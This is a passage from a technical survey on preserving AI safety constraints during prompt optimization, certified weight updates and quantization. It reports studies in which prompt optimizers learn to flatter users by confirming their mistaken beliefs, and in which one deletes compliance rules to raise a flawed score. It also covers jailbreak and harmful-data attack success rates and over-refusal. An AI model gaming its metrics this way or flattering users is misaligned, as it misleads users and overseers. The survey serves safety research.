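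A multiplier can still help reveal that a constraint can't be satisfied. If the compiler finds only A, F and G, the violation rate exceeds the limit in every round and λ grows forever. Ramirez and colleagues note that such growth often has this cause.

### A hard filter

A filter discards every candidate that breaks the limit and picks the best of the rest. From A, B and Z it picks B, and from A, F and G it picks nothing. Returning nothing is safe if the shop can keep its old prompt. A filter can also work on single actions. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has an agent generate several possible outputs, asks a judge model to rank them, and halts if they all violate the constraints.

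A filter gives no direction during a search. If every early candidate fails, a filter rejects one with 2.5 percent violations just as it rejects one with 60 percent, while a multiplier favors the candidate closer to the limit. The two work well together because the multiplier can steer the search and a filter at the end can keep a round like round 4 from deciding the result.

Filters also act on measured rates, which are uncertain. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, allow for this by splitting the data. Their algorithm trains a candidate on one part, under a deliberately pessimistic version of the constraint, and tests it on the other part. It returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on the average cost is within the limit, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found". The bound is:

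mean + t × (standard deviation)/√m

where m is the number of test samples and t depends on the required confidence. If B fails on 3 of 200 requests, its measured rate is 1.5 percent, but the bound at 95 percent confidence is about 2.9 percent and B is rejected. With the same measured rate, the shop would need about 1,600 requests to accept it. Chittepu and colleagues used the method on models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. Their guarantee concerns the average score from a learned cost model, so it can't correct that model's blind spots.

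### Projection onto a certified region

The methods described above test candidates one by one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead prove in advance that a whole region of weights is safe, then keep every later update inside it.

The target is the safe update described earlier, which keeps expected violations within a limit δ regardless of the new training data. A training procedure that always meets this limit is called a δ-safe update mechanism. In the experiments, the violation measure φ is one minus the accuracy on an earlier task.

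To get such a mechanism, they look for a locally invariant domain, a connected region around the current weights in which every point meets the limit. The simplest shape is a box, which gives each weight its own permitted interval. Any procedure that stays in the box is δ-safe, however it chooses its updates. The box also prevents the drift that comes from comparing each version with the last, because its bounds stay fixed across successive updates.

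Checking every point in a box separately is impossible, so the method calculates with intervals. In a toy example, a model refuses when its final layer's score is positive, and a harmful request gives that layer the inputs 1 and 2. If the first weight lies anywhere from 0.30 to 0.50 and the second anywhere from −0.10 to 0.10, the score lies between 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 and 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70, so every model in the box refuses. If the second interval widens to between −0.20 and 0.20, the lowest score is −0.10 and the proof fails. In a deep network, the output intervals of one layer become the inputs of the next. This takes at most four times as much computation as running the model normally.

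A larger box leaves more room to learn, so the method searches for a large one, again with a multiplier. It maximizes

size of box + λ(δ − worst-case average of φ over the box)

and raises λ when the worst case exceeds δ. The search uses a smooth substitute for accuracy, then certifies the finished box with accuracy itself. Size turned out to be a poor guide to usefulness, because the search tended to widen the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output. The boxes that best allowed the model to learn its next task appeared early, so the method saves boxes along the way. It can also use a little data from the next task to decide which weights need room. In one test on handwritten digits, this raised accuracy on the next task from 20 to 73 percent.

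Projecting onto a box is simple. If a training step moves a weight to 0.62 and its interval ends at 0.50, the method sets the weight to 0.50.

A final correction allows for the fact that the measured φ comes from a finite sample. For a measure between 0 and 1 and N independent test cases, the limit holds with probability at least 1 − β if the measured worst case is no higher than

δ − √(log(1/β)/(2N))

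At 95 percent confidence and 1,000 requests, the subtracted term is 3.9 percentage points, so the shop couldn't certify its 2 percent limit on that sample even if no request failed. It would need about 3,750 requests without a failure, or about 60,000 if the worst-case rate were 1.5 percent. Chittepu and colleagues' bound needs far fewer requests because it uses the measured spread and assumes the average is roughly normally distributed.

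The experiments are small by the standards of current language models. On handwritten digits, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a complete network with two convolutional layers of eight channels each and one dense layer. Training on two tasks in sequence took 43 seconds, including 13 to find the region, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training. On color photographs they used ResNet18, which has about 11 million weights, but after the first task they updated and certified only the classifier on top. In the language-model experiments, five models turned text into lists of numbers, and a single linear layer, the only part certified, learned from those numbers to detect hate speech. The certificates guaranteed substantial accuracy on the original dataset after updates on five others. Interval bounds become looser with depth, and in a deep network the early layers may have almost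 no room to change.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applied the idea to agents that cross a small grid without falling into holes. After retraining on a new layout, an unconstrained agent still chose a safe action in 88 percent of the old layout's dangerous squares. With a penalty on changes to important weights, the figure was 94 percent, and with projection it was 100 percent. All three agents solved the new layout completely, so the guarantee did not reduce performance on it. But the proof requires a complete list of dangerous situations and an agent that always takes its most probable action, so it does not cover a customer-support agent, which faces an open-ended set of requests and usually picks its words partly at random.

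For large language models, the available projections are heuristic. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes SafeLoRA, which defines a "safety subspace" from the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training. When a fine-tuning update departs too far from that subspace, SafeLoRA projects the update onto it. The method needs little enough compute to use on real models, but there is no proof that the resulting model is safe.

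### What a certified region could cover

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested only further training of the same network, so the claim that it covers the shop's four steps is an inference from the definition, not an experimental result.

Quantization is the most promising case, because a model with rounded weights is still a point in the same weight space. With the scale of 0.10 from the earlier rounding example, rounding to the nearest value moves a weight by at most 0.05. If every interval extends at least that far on both sides of the original weight, the rounded model lies inside the box and the certificate still holds. But if a weight may vary only between 0.33 and 0.39, no 4-bit value is allowed, because 0.30 and 0.40 are both outside the interval. That could easily happen in the early layers of a deep model, where the intervals are tightest. Rounding the activations would also break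 the proof, since it changes the calculation and not only the weights.

A certified region in the teacher's weight space usually can't constrain distillation. A student with a different architecture has a different number of weights, connected differently, so it isn't a point in that space and can't be projected into the region. The developer would have to train the student to be safe first and then certify a new region around it, which would protect only against later changes.

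Prompt compilation and scaffold tuning do not change the weights, so the model stays inside the certified box of weights. But the certificate assumes inputs like those in the test sample, and a new prompt changes the input on every request. For example, a prompt that tells the agent never to refuse a customer would pass the check on weights. These two steps therefore require constraints based on measured behavior.

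## Prompt compilation under safety constraints

### Does ordinary compilation lower safety?

The search that deleted the shop's identity check was hypothetical. To test whether this happens in practice, someone would have to compile a prompt for a harmless task, with no safety score in the metric, then send harmful requests to the same model under the old and new prompts. Few such measurements have been published, and the closest ones differ from this design in an important way.

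Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, had GPT-4.1 revise the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" over 50 steps to raise a score, which differed between runs. During each run, they measured the attack success rate on 300 harmful requests kept out of the optimization. When the score was a reward model's rating of helpfulness, the attack success rate started at 7 percent and never exceeded 5 percent afterwards. When it was the same model's rating of correctness, the rate rose from 8 percent to as much as 27 percent. With a third score, from a reward model of the Safe RLHF project, it reached 24 percent. These are the highest attack success rates from each run, so the last prompt may have been safer. But the standard error of an 8 percent rate on 300 requests is only about 1.6 points, so chance can't explain a rise of that size.

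Zhao and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness rating already includes some harmlessness, while the correctness rating does not. Unlike in ordinary compilation, every training request in these runs was harmful. In the helpfulness run, the optimizer responded to its first batch by adding safety instructions to the prompt, and a batch of tickets about late deliveries would give it no reason to do that. In the correctness run, it practiced answering harmful requests, which the shop's compiler would never do. The choice of metric can therefore decide whether a prompt optimizer makes a model slightly safer or more than triples its failures, but these figures don't show how much a typical harmless metric would weaken safety.

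*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an incident from everyday use of a system that optimizes prompts for reviewing contracts. A data bug had labeled an agreement as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the metric counted this as a false alarm, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt. This raised the agent's score but made its reviews worse. This is a single incident and concerns a compliance rule instead of a refusal, but the process is the same as in the shop example.

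Prompt optimization can instead improve safety when safety is the metric. *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (Lemos, Alves and Ferraz, 2025) used DSPy to improve a prompt that detects jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a model's safeguards. The share of jailbreaks caught, which was the metric, rose from 82 to 100 percent. The test had only 50 prompts, and the hosting service's content filter blocked several of them, which helped the result.

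Corrupted feedback can also steer an optimizer toward unsafe prompts, so the scores need protection as well as the prompt.

A person can at least read a compiled prompt. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (updated 2026), Biddulph and colleagues ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. One reward favored agreeing with the mistaken ideas of users who tended to trust AI advice. GEPA produced a prompt with plain-English instructions to sort users into skeptics and believers, debunk the skeptics' ideas and confirm the believers'. Deleting such instructions made the behavior less common, although leftover phrases sometimes still caused it. A missing instruction is harder to spot than a harmful one, because the shop has to compare the new prompt with the old one to notice that the identity check is gone.

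### How CAPO searches

CAPO, which Dong and colleagues at Microsoft released in August 2026, gives each requirement its own measured cost and its own limit. It rewrites only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. Each limit has an adaptive multiplier of the kind described earlier, starting at 1. In the standard setup, a round goes as follows:

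1. CAPO tests every prompt in its pool and ranks them by task score minus each excess cost times its multiplier.
2. It draws four parent prompts at random, favoring those with high ranks.
3. A critic model reads transcripts of each parent's failures and summarizes them, grouped by limit.
4. A second model receives the summary and the current multipliers, and writes two new versions of each parent. It gives more attention to limits with larger multipliers.
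5. CAPO tests the new versions, then raises the multiplier of every limit that the top-ranked prompt exceeds and lowers the others.
6. The six best prompts, old or new, stay in the pool.

A bad rewrite does little harm because its parent prompt stays in the pool for the next round. Each requirement can also have its own test examples. The shop could measure its task score on past tickets, refusals on harmful requests, and over-refusal on harmless ones. After at most six rounds, CAPO returns the top-ranked prompt even if no prompt in the pool meets every limit, so whoever runs it still has to check the result.

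The units used for each constraint affect the search more than they should. Suppose the shop's best prompt has a violation rate of 6 percent and the limit is 2 percent. With the default step size of 4, the violation multiplier rises by 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 in that round. CAPO measures excess tool calls as a fraction of the calls in a reference solution, so an agent that exceeds its limit by 60 percentage points raises the tool-call multiplier by 2.4. With only six rounds, the search could penalize a few percent of serious failures much less than repeated lookups of the same order. Dividing each excess by its limit would reduce the imbalance.

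### Results on customer-service tasks

The main test used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company while following the company's policy. Dong and colleagues ran each domain with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1. CAPO produced a feasible prompt in all six combinations of domain and model. Of the three optimizers they compared it with, APO and GEPA each produced one in a single combination, and MOPO produced none.

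The limits covered hand-offs to human staff, excess tool calls and prompt length, none of which measures harm. A limit on hand-offs could even make the shop's agent less safe, since the agent must involve an employee before issuing a large refund. CAPO's airline prompt tells the agent to ask for a human only when no permitted combination of actions can complete the request.

The other optimizers also received every cost measurement. APO and GEPA combined the costs with the task score using fixed, equal weights, and MOPO kept the prompts on the Pareto front. Nobody tuned the fixed weights, so the comparison somewhat favors CAPO. But another experiment suggests that the changing multipliers matter. When Dong and colleagues only stated the limits, without updating any weights, the airline agent's excess tool use was 207 percent, against a limit of 105 percent.

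The test sets were small, with 20 tasks for the airline and 40 for each of the other two domains, and some prompts passed or failed narrowly. CAPO's airline prompt for GPT-5-mini passed with excess tool use of 104.9 percent against a limit of 105, with a standard error of about nine points. MOPO's telecom prompt for the same model failed only because it was 5,016 characters long, 16 over the limit. Dong and colleagues write that the best feasible CAPO prompt was always at least as accurate as the initial prompt, but their own results show accuracy falling from 55 to 45 percent, or two of 20 tasks, for the airline with GPT-5.1. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single result because many of the failures were large. For example, GEPA's telecom prompt for GPT-5.1 had excess tool use of 372 percent against a limit of 80. CAPO was also the only method to meet the limits in all three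 domains with a smaller open model, Ministral-8B.

CAPO depends on fairly accurate cost measurements. Dong and colleagues added random noise to the costs that set the multipliers and decide whether a prompt is feasible. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 (50 percentage points), the retail prompt stayed within its limits, but the airline and telecom prompts each exceeded at least one. At a standard deviation of 2, all three did. Sampling error in a refusal rate is far smaller than this. But the experiment was also lenient, because it still ranked prompts by their exact costs and the errors averaged out to zero. A judge model that consistently misses the same kind of harm would bias every part of the search in the same direction.

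A second version, DCAPO, trains the model that rewrites the prompts. This model first learns to imitate edits that worked in CAPO runs. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for prompts that rank higher, while the agent's weights stay fixed. DCAPO met every limit in all three domains, with agents of 8 and 32 billion parameters. A rewriter trained on telecom tasks reduced tool use in the other two domains, but did not bring it below the limit in either.

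For comparison, Dong and colleagues also trained the agents themselves, using fixed penalties. Under the stricter penalties, the larger agent stayed within every limit in all three domains but completed none of the airline tasks and only one of the 40 telecom tasks.

### Safety as a threshold in the chatbot test

Another of the paper's experiments measured safety directly, with grade-school mathematics as the task and four limits. At most 15 percent of answers could exceed 512 characters, and the model could fail to refuse at most 5 percent of harmful requests and refuse at most 12 percent of harmless ones. The fourth limit, on mistakes in counting letters, had no effect because every prompt met it. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a standard collection, and the two refusal tests had 128 requests each. The CAPO(EA) variant allows every prompt in the pool to become a parent.

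| Prompt | Math accuracy | Long answers (limit 15%) | Harmful requests not refused (limit 5%) | Harmless requests refused (limit 12%) | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 93.0% | 78.1% | 0.8% | 17.2% | no |
| APO | 88.3% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 12.5% | no |
| GEPA | 92.2% | 5.5% | 0.8% | 15.6% | no |
| MOPO | 89.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 13.3% | no |
| CAPO(EA) | 92.2% | 0% | 3.1% | 10.2% | yes |
| CAPO | 89.8% | 0.8% | 0% | 7.8% | yes |

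No prompt broke the safety limit. The initial prompt failed on length and over-refusal, and the prompts from the other three optimizers failed on over-refusal alone. APO's prompt refused 16 harmless requests, one more than the limit allows. The experiment is therefore good evidence that CAPO can reduce over-refusal while staying within a safety limit. It is no evidence that CAPO protects safety where other optimizers lose it. Every method had a safety score, so the experiment also can't show what a compiler does without one.

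The initial prompt let through one harmful request in 128, and the CAPO(EA) prompt let through four. The CAPO(EA) prompt still counts as feasible, and would have with six failures. The three extra failures could be chance, but a real fourfold increase would also have met the threshold. Four failures in 128 also don't establish that the true failure rate is within the limit, since it could be as high as about 7 percent.

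The multiplier updates make such a loss likely. The initial prompt's violation rate was far below the safety limit, while its over-refusal rate was well above its own limit. If the top-ranked prompt stays at 0.8 percent violations, the safety multiplier falls by 4 × 0.042, or about 0.17, each round and reaches zero after six rounds. Violations then no longer count against a prompt. Meanwhile, the over-refusal multiplier grows, and the easiest way to refuse fewer harmless requests is often to refuse fewer requests of every kind. The safety multiplier stays at zero until a top-ranked prompt's violation rate exceeds 5 percent.

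Hand-offs rose similarly, from 5 to 25 percent of conversations, when Dong and colleagues optimized an airline prompt on tasks unlike those in the test. The prompt remained feasible because the limit was 35 percent.

A threshold like this therefore does little to keep a system as safe as it was. A non-inferiority margin of one percentage point against the initial prompt would set the limit at 1.8 percent, which allows two failures in 128 requests. CAPO's main prompt would pass and the CAPO(EA) prompt would fail, although with so few requests, chance would often determine a result this close.

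CAPO's main prompt improved on both refusal measures, which suggests that improving one doesn't have to worsen the other. But its wording gives some reason for caution. It tells the model to answer educational, hypothetical or fictional requests with "specific, context-framed, actionable examples" that cannot cause harm, and to reformulate borderline requests instead of refusing them. These instructions probably explain much of the drop in over-refusal. However, most AdvBench requests state their harmful purpose openly, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence of how the model would answer a customer who wants to know how to make toxic gas for a novel. The shop would have to include disguised requests like this one in its own safety test before relying on such a prompt.

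### Rules about the text of the prompt

An older approach treats safety as a second goal. *Survival of the Safest* (2024) evolved prompts by alternating between task performance and security. Users could weight the two goals and choose from a pool of finished prompts, but the weights don't set a minimum level of security.

*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Prompt, which optimizes prompts under hard business rules in a system that serves real customers. It usually runs once a week. A language model writes the first set of prompts from a list of the rules. In each generation, Auto-Prompt scores the prompts, keeps the best, combines pairs of them and makes small changes to the results. It enforces the business rules separately from the score, by discarding any prompt that violates one or setting its fitness to zero before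 choosing the next parents. Wang and colleagues conclude that the search preserves the required behaviors "by construction".

Wang and colleagues tested Auto-Prompt on 30 customer-routing cases. In two generations, the average prompt's accuracy rose from 62.6 to 68.0 percent, and the best prompt went from 20 correct cases to 22. In a two-week trial with randomly assigned users, the share of product questions that the agent resolved without a human rose from 33.7 to 42.7 percent, and the share of cancellations it completed alone rose from 61.9 to 66.6 percent. The new system also had a different way of retrieving help articles and a new evaluation process, so the trial does not show how much the prompts contributed. Wang and colleagues say that moderation incidents and customer satisfaction did not get worse, but they give no figures.

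LinkedIn doesn't report how often prompts complied with the business rules before or after optimization, or explain how the system decides that a prompt violates a rule. The published pseudocode uses the rules only to write the first generation of prompts. LinkedIn may well filter every later generation too, but its claim that behavior is preserved is based on the system's design rather than a test.

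*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes limits on a prompt's text from limits on the behavior it causes, and notes that a one-line instruction can change behavior substantially while a long addition may do almost nothing. Even a perfect filter of this kind can therefore ensure only that the shop's sentence about refunds above $200 is still in the prompt, not that the model obeys it after the search has added a paragraph about resolving every ticket quickly. CAPO does measure what the model does, but only on a sample, so it would accept a prompt without the sentence if the sampled runs went well.

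The contract-review system uses both kinds of limit. Before an edit takes effect, ordinary code checks that it adds few examples, changes few instructions, doesn't tell the agent to read files or run commands, and leaves the output format intact. A language model also reviews the edit but can't overrule these checks. The system then reruns its tests and reverses the edit if the pass rate has fallen. In about fifty rounds, Wahi counted 13 rejections and reversals. Six followed a drop in the pass rate, which in one case fell from 88.9 to 33.3 percent.

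These checks might still have allowed the optimizer to delete the tax rules. Removing a rule or two can fit within the cap on edits, and because of the faulty label in the test data, the deletion would have raised the pass rate. Keeping required rules in a separate input that the optimizer can't edit, as Susnjak does with GEPA, would have prevented the deletion regardless of the labels.

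## What quantization does to safety and how quantizers can protect it

A prompt optimizer can preserve a required rule by leaving that line of text unchanged, but a quantizer has no equivalent way to preserve a refusal, which depends on many weights at once. The quantizer rounds nearly all of those weights, and the measures used to guide it barely change when a refusal is lost.

### Why a small error can cost a refusal

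Engineers usually judge a quantized model by its reconstruction error and its perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's next-token predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

Both measures are averages, so they can miss a change in the single token that decides a refusal. In the earlier novelist example, suppose rounding lowers the probability of refusing from 0.52 to 0.48, enough to flip the answer. If a test text as long as GPTQ's calibration set, about 262,000 tokens, contains that refusal, the loss on one token rises by 0.08, which raises a perplexity of 8 by about 0.000002. Other small disturbances could also flip a refusal, and *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists random noise and hardware faults alongside quantization as possible causes of lost safety.

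Perplexity can even favor the less safe model. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, give Llama-3.1-8B a perplexity of 6.14 on Wikipedia text before its instruction and safety training, and 7.23 afterwards. A quantized model that slid partway back toward its untrained state might therefore look better on this measure. They also rounded the safety-trained model to 4 bits, both weights and activations, with four different objectives in the same framework:

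| Objective | Output error | Perplexity | General knowledge | Safety questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.437 | 8.37 | 62.2% | 57.2% |
| KL divergence | 0.449 | 8.28 | 62.3% | 58.0% |
| KL on the likeliest tokens | 0.457 | 8.29 | 62.8% | 57.5% |
| Contrastive loss (their own) | 0.456 | 8.41 | 62.7% | 60.1% |

Each objective did best on a different measure, and the one with the worst perplexity came closest to the unquantized model's safety score of 62.6 percent.

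SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam, so it tests whether a model recognizes unsafe behavior, not whether it refuses unsafe requests. Quantization can harm one ability much more than the other. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports that GPTQ cut Llama-3.1-8B's SafetyBench score from 76.5 to 34.7 percent. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 requests that a model should decline, the attack success rate rose only from 6.1 to 6.7 percent.

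### What the Q-resafe tests found

Chen and colleagues measured attack success directly, using harmful requests from AdvBench. Before quantization, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3 percent of the requests and Gemma-7B-Instruct with 9.2 percent. They tried four quantizers at 8 and 4 bits. AWQ only rounds, while AQLM is a post-training method that also fine-tunes the model. LLM-QAT and QLoRA use quantization-aware training. LLM-QAT trains all the weights, and QLoRA trains a small set of added ones.

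The three quantizers that train the model need example conversations. Chen and colleagues supplied either harmless chats, ten harmful requests with harmful answers, or ten examples that contain nothing toxic but teach absolute obedience. These are the attack success rates at 4 bits for the harmless and the openly harmful data:

| Version | Llama-2, harmless data | Llama-2, harmful data | Gemma, harmless data | Gemma, harmful data |
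|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without quantization | not reported | 50.0% | not reported | 42.3% |
| AQLM | 18.5% | 77.4% | 25.3% | 55.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 71.2% | 20.7% | 52.9% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 85.3% | 39.4% | 61.3% |

Much of the damage in the harmful columns comes from the data. With 100 harmful examples instead of ten, the unquantized Llama-2 complied with 80.3 percent of requests, and the quantized versions with 82 to 96 percent. The unquantized Gemma complied with 70.0 percent, and the AQLM version with 66.0 percent.

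The harmless columns have no such control, although fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by itself. At 8 and 4 bits, fine-tuning seems a more likely cause of the loss of safety than rounding. For the same range of weights, the steps between 4-bit values are 17 times as wide as those between 8-bit values, so if rounding caused most of the loss, the 8-bit model should have been much safer than the 4-bit one. But AQLM's attack success rate on Llama-2 was 17.1 percent at 8 bits and 18.5 percent at 4. Below 4 bits, rounding clearly matters, since the rate rose to 28.6 percent at 3 bits and 40.1 percent at 2.

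AWQ should give a cleaner test because it involves no fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues list an attack success rate of 42.4 percent for Llama-2 at 4 bits, measured with the model picking at random among the most likely tokens that together hold 70 percent of the probability. With the same sampling, the unquantized model's rate was 25.1 percent. At a temperature of 0.95, another way to control randomness, the rates were 37.1 percent with quantization and 29.8 percent without it. An appendix sets the 42.4 percent beside a rate of 0.3 percent for the unquantized model, which is easy to misread as the effect of quantization alone because the sampling also differed.

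Across six such settings, 4-bit AWQ added between 4.5 and 17.3 points for Llama-2 and between 5.7 and 7.5 for Gemma. That is a substantial loss, but far smaller than the 140-fold increase that the mismatched figures suggest. Conversation quality hardly changed. Llama-2's score from a GPT-4 judge fell from 6.65 to 6.51 out of 10.

### Why studies disagree

Other researchers have found smaller losses, or gains. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantization usually weakens safety but can also make a model more likely to refuse. Al Hakim and colleagues cite two earlier studies with mixed results. Kumar and colleagues found that moderate post-training quantization may improve resistance to jailbreaks, while heavier quantization reduces it. Belkhiter and colleagues found that quantized models were more resistant to transferred attacks but more vulnerable to direct ones.

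Differences between models can't explain all of this, because the same quantizer can evidently appear to help or harm the same model depending on the test requests. Chen's and Al Hakim's teams both applied 4-bit AWQ to Gemma-7B-Instruct and attacked it by varying the sampling. Chen's team found a loss of at least 5.7 points on AdvBench. Al Hakim's team used 300 requests from HEx-PHI and judged the worst of 49 responses to each. The attack succeeded on 28 requests before quantization and 26 after. On Do-Not-Answer, however, the team found that quantization raised attack success from 5.4 to 8.0 percent.

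The effect of quantization on safety also varies by language. Al Hakim and colleagues tested this with MultiJail, which has the same 315 unsafe prompts in several languages. With GPTQ, the share of safe replies from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 83.3 to 78.7 percent in English, from 15.2 to 6.9 percent in Korean and from 31.9 to 15.3 percent in Arabic. In Korean, the share of harmful replies also fell, from 26.3 to 20.5 percent, while the share of irrelevant or garbled replies rose from 58.1 to 72.2 percent because the model had lost some of its ability in the language. Gemma's result was more serious because its share of harmful Korean replies rose from 40.8 to 46.6 percent.

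Judges handle garbled replies inconsistently. SmoothQuant, which rounds weights and activations to 8 bits, broke Gemma so badly that a judge with an "invalid" option labeled 99.8 percent of its English replies invalid. On Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI, the classifiers counted every reply from the same model as a successful attack. Al Hakim and colleagues sensibly left the SmoothQuant version of Gemma out of their analysis.

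The 8-bit formats did best in tests by Al Hakim and colleagues. With FP8 and LLM.int8(), attack success on HEx-PHI stayed within one point of the original for all three models (Gemma, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5). They credit dynamic quantization, which sets the scale for activations while the model runs. But the less stable methods, GPTQ and AWQ, used 4 bits, so precision could explain the difference equally well. SmoothQuant, which uses 8 bits and fixed scales, was almost as stable on Llama and Qwen. Chen and colleagues report a much worse 19.2 percent attack success for LLM.int8(), and 35.2 percent for a 4-bit floating-point format, but give no unquantized figure from the same test.

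Researchers also disagree about whether quantization-aware training is safer than post-training quantization. Chen and colleagues conclude that it generally is, provided the training data are harmless, but Al Hakim and colleagues cite the same paper for the opposite view. The figures for LLM-QAT support Chen and colleagues' conclusion, but QLoRA, also a quantization-aware method, was the worst of the four quantizers on harmless data. The label probably matters less than the data the quantizer trains on and the weights it trains. AQLM, for example, is classed as post-training quantization but also fine-tunes the model.

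The models in these studies all date from 2023 or 2024 and have at most 13 billion weights. None of the studies covers NVFP4 or MXFP4, the 4-bit formats that recent AI chips support. Kharinaev and colleagues found that larger models behave more consistently across quantization methods, so today's large models may lose less safety. The shop can't assume that, so it should test its own agent before and after quantization, with the same sampling settings and in every language its customers use.

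### Protecting refusals during rounding

Four methods try to keep or restore refusals. A contrastive loss and critical weight protection change the rounding itself, so they loosely constrain the quantization step. Q-resafe repairs a model after quantization, and Q-realign uses quantization to repair damage from earlier fine-tuning. Unlike a certified weight region, none of these methods guarantees a bound on the violation rate, so developers would still have to test the quantized model, especially since some faults appear only after quantization.

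Wee and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and learn a matrix T for each layer. Since WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X), this matrix leaves the layer's output unchanged before rounding, but it changes which numbers the quantizer has to round. To choose T, the method compares the quantized model Q with the safety-trained model F and with the base model P, which is the same model before that training. It minimizes

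KL(F ‖ Q) − α × KL(P ‖ Q)

The first term pulls Q toward F on the 500 tokens to which F assigns the highest probability. The second pushes Q away from P on the 500 tokens where F and P differ most. Wee and colleagues set α to 0.75.

The loss can push the quantized model to refuse more often than F does. Suppose only two tokens matter, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. F assigns them probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, and P assigns them 0.10 and 0.90. A quantized model that copies F exactly has a loss of −0.30. A model that refuses with probability 0.90 has a lower loss, −0.85, and the loss keeps falling as that probability approaches 1. Wee and colleagues write that an exact copy of F is optimal for a version with α = 1 and the whole vocabulary, but this example contradicts that. When they ran that version, perplexity rose to about 69,000, while the version limited to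 500 tokens stayed stable at 8.43. Rewarding the model for refusing more than F could still cause over-refusal, which they did not measure.

The method needs only 128 passages of Wikipedia text and no safety data, so its objective includes no harmful requests. The differences between F and P on encyclopedia articles may reflect style as much as safety.

On SafetyBench, the contrastive loss beat the strongest rival quantizer by 2.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.8 for Llama-2-7B and 0.3 for Qwen2-7B. In the published tuning experiments, which used Llama-3.1-8B, α = 0.75 and 500 tokens worked best, so some of that model's larger gain may come from the tuning. The method also did best against AdvBench requests on Qwen2-7B.

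The tradeoff is small. Quantizing Llama-2-7B took 26 minutes on one GPU instead of 22, and average accuracy on eleven general tasks was 1.1 points lower than the rival's. The finished model runs no slower. However, the developer needs the base model's weights, and α, a fixed weight of the kind discussed earlier, does not set a limit on violations.

Critical weight protection leaves some weights unrounded. Al Hakim and colleagues score each weight by

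safety sensitivity − β × general sensitivity

A weight's sensitivity is its average squared gradient, which measures how strongly the model's loss reacts to a small change in that weight. The method computes sensitivity on 128 AdvBench examples for safety and 128 ordinary instructions for general ability, with β = 1. It then adds a similar score for fairness, keeps the top 60 percent of weights at 16 bits, and rounds the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

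Keeping 60 percent of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4 gives up most of the savings. The average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, nearly three times the size of a plain 4-bit model, not counting any record of which weights stay at 16 bits. Keeping only 20 percent at 16 bits lowers the average to 6.4. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the 20 percent version had an attack success rate of 4.8 percent on Do-Not-Answer, compared with 6.0 for plain AWQ and 6.1 for the original model. But its SafetyBench score was 73.8 percent, below plain AWQ's 75.9.

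Some gains are too large to count as preservation. With 60 percent of the weights protected, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies to 66.1 percent of the Korean requests, compared with 9.6 percent under plain AWQ and 15.2 percent before quantization. Keeping original weights should bring a model back toward its original behavior, but this result is 51 points above it. The model did well on a general test of instruction following, so it wasn't broken. But over-refusal wasn't tested, so the model may just have refused more Korean requests of every kind.

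Chen and colleagues tried a similar method with AWQ, scoring each weight by the size of the weight times its gradient. Attack success fell from 42.4 percent with plain AWQ to 25.0 percent under the same sampling, close to the unquantized model's 25.1 percent. When Al Hakim's team compared the two scoring rules with 20 percent of weights protected, Chen's rule did better on Do-Not-Answer (3.4 against 4.8 percent) and worse on HEx-PHI (9.3 against 6.7 percent). Neither rule limits the combined effect of the rounded weights, so a refusal can still turn into compliance even if every weight marked as critical is intact.

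### Repairing a model after damage

Q-resafe's main method trains the quantized model to prefer the original's answers. For each prompt, both models write a response. Chen and colleagues label the original model's response y₊ as preferred and the quantized model's response y₋ as rejected, so nobody has to rate them. Training then minimizes a loss from direct preference optimization, a standard way to train on pairs of answers:

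−log σ(β log[Q(y₊)/Q₀(y₊)] − β log[Q(y₋)/Q₀(y₋)])

Q₀ is the quantized model before the repair, Q is the model being repaired, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69, and falls as Q makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

To protect the model's other abilities, the method changes only the 60 percent of weights with the highest importance scores, and recalculates those scores every 1,000 steps. It then rounds the changes to the same low-precision format.

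With harmless data, the repaired 4-bit Llama-2 complied with 1.8 percent of AdvBench requests, compared with 16.9 to 42.3 percent for the other quantizers that use training and 0.3 percent for the original model. The repaired Gemma complied with 10.1 percent, close to the original's 9.2 percent. With the ten openly harmful examples, the repaired Llama-2 still complied with 13.5 percent. Changing only the top 20 percent of weights left attack success at 13.9 percent, even with harmless data.

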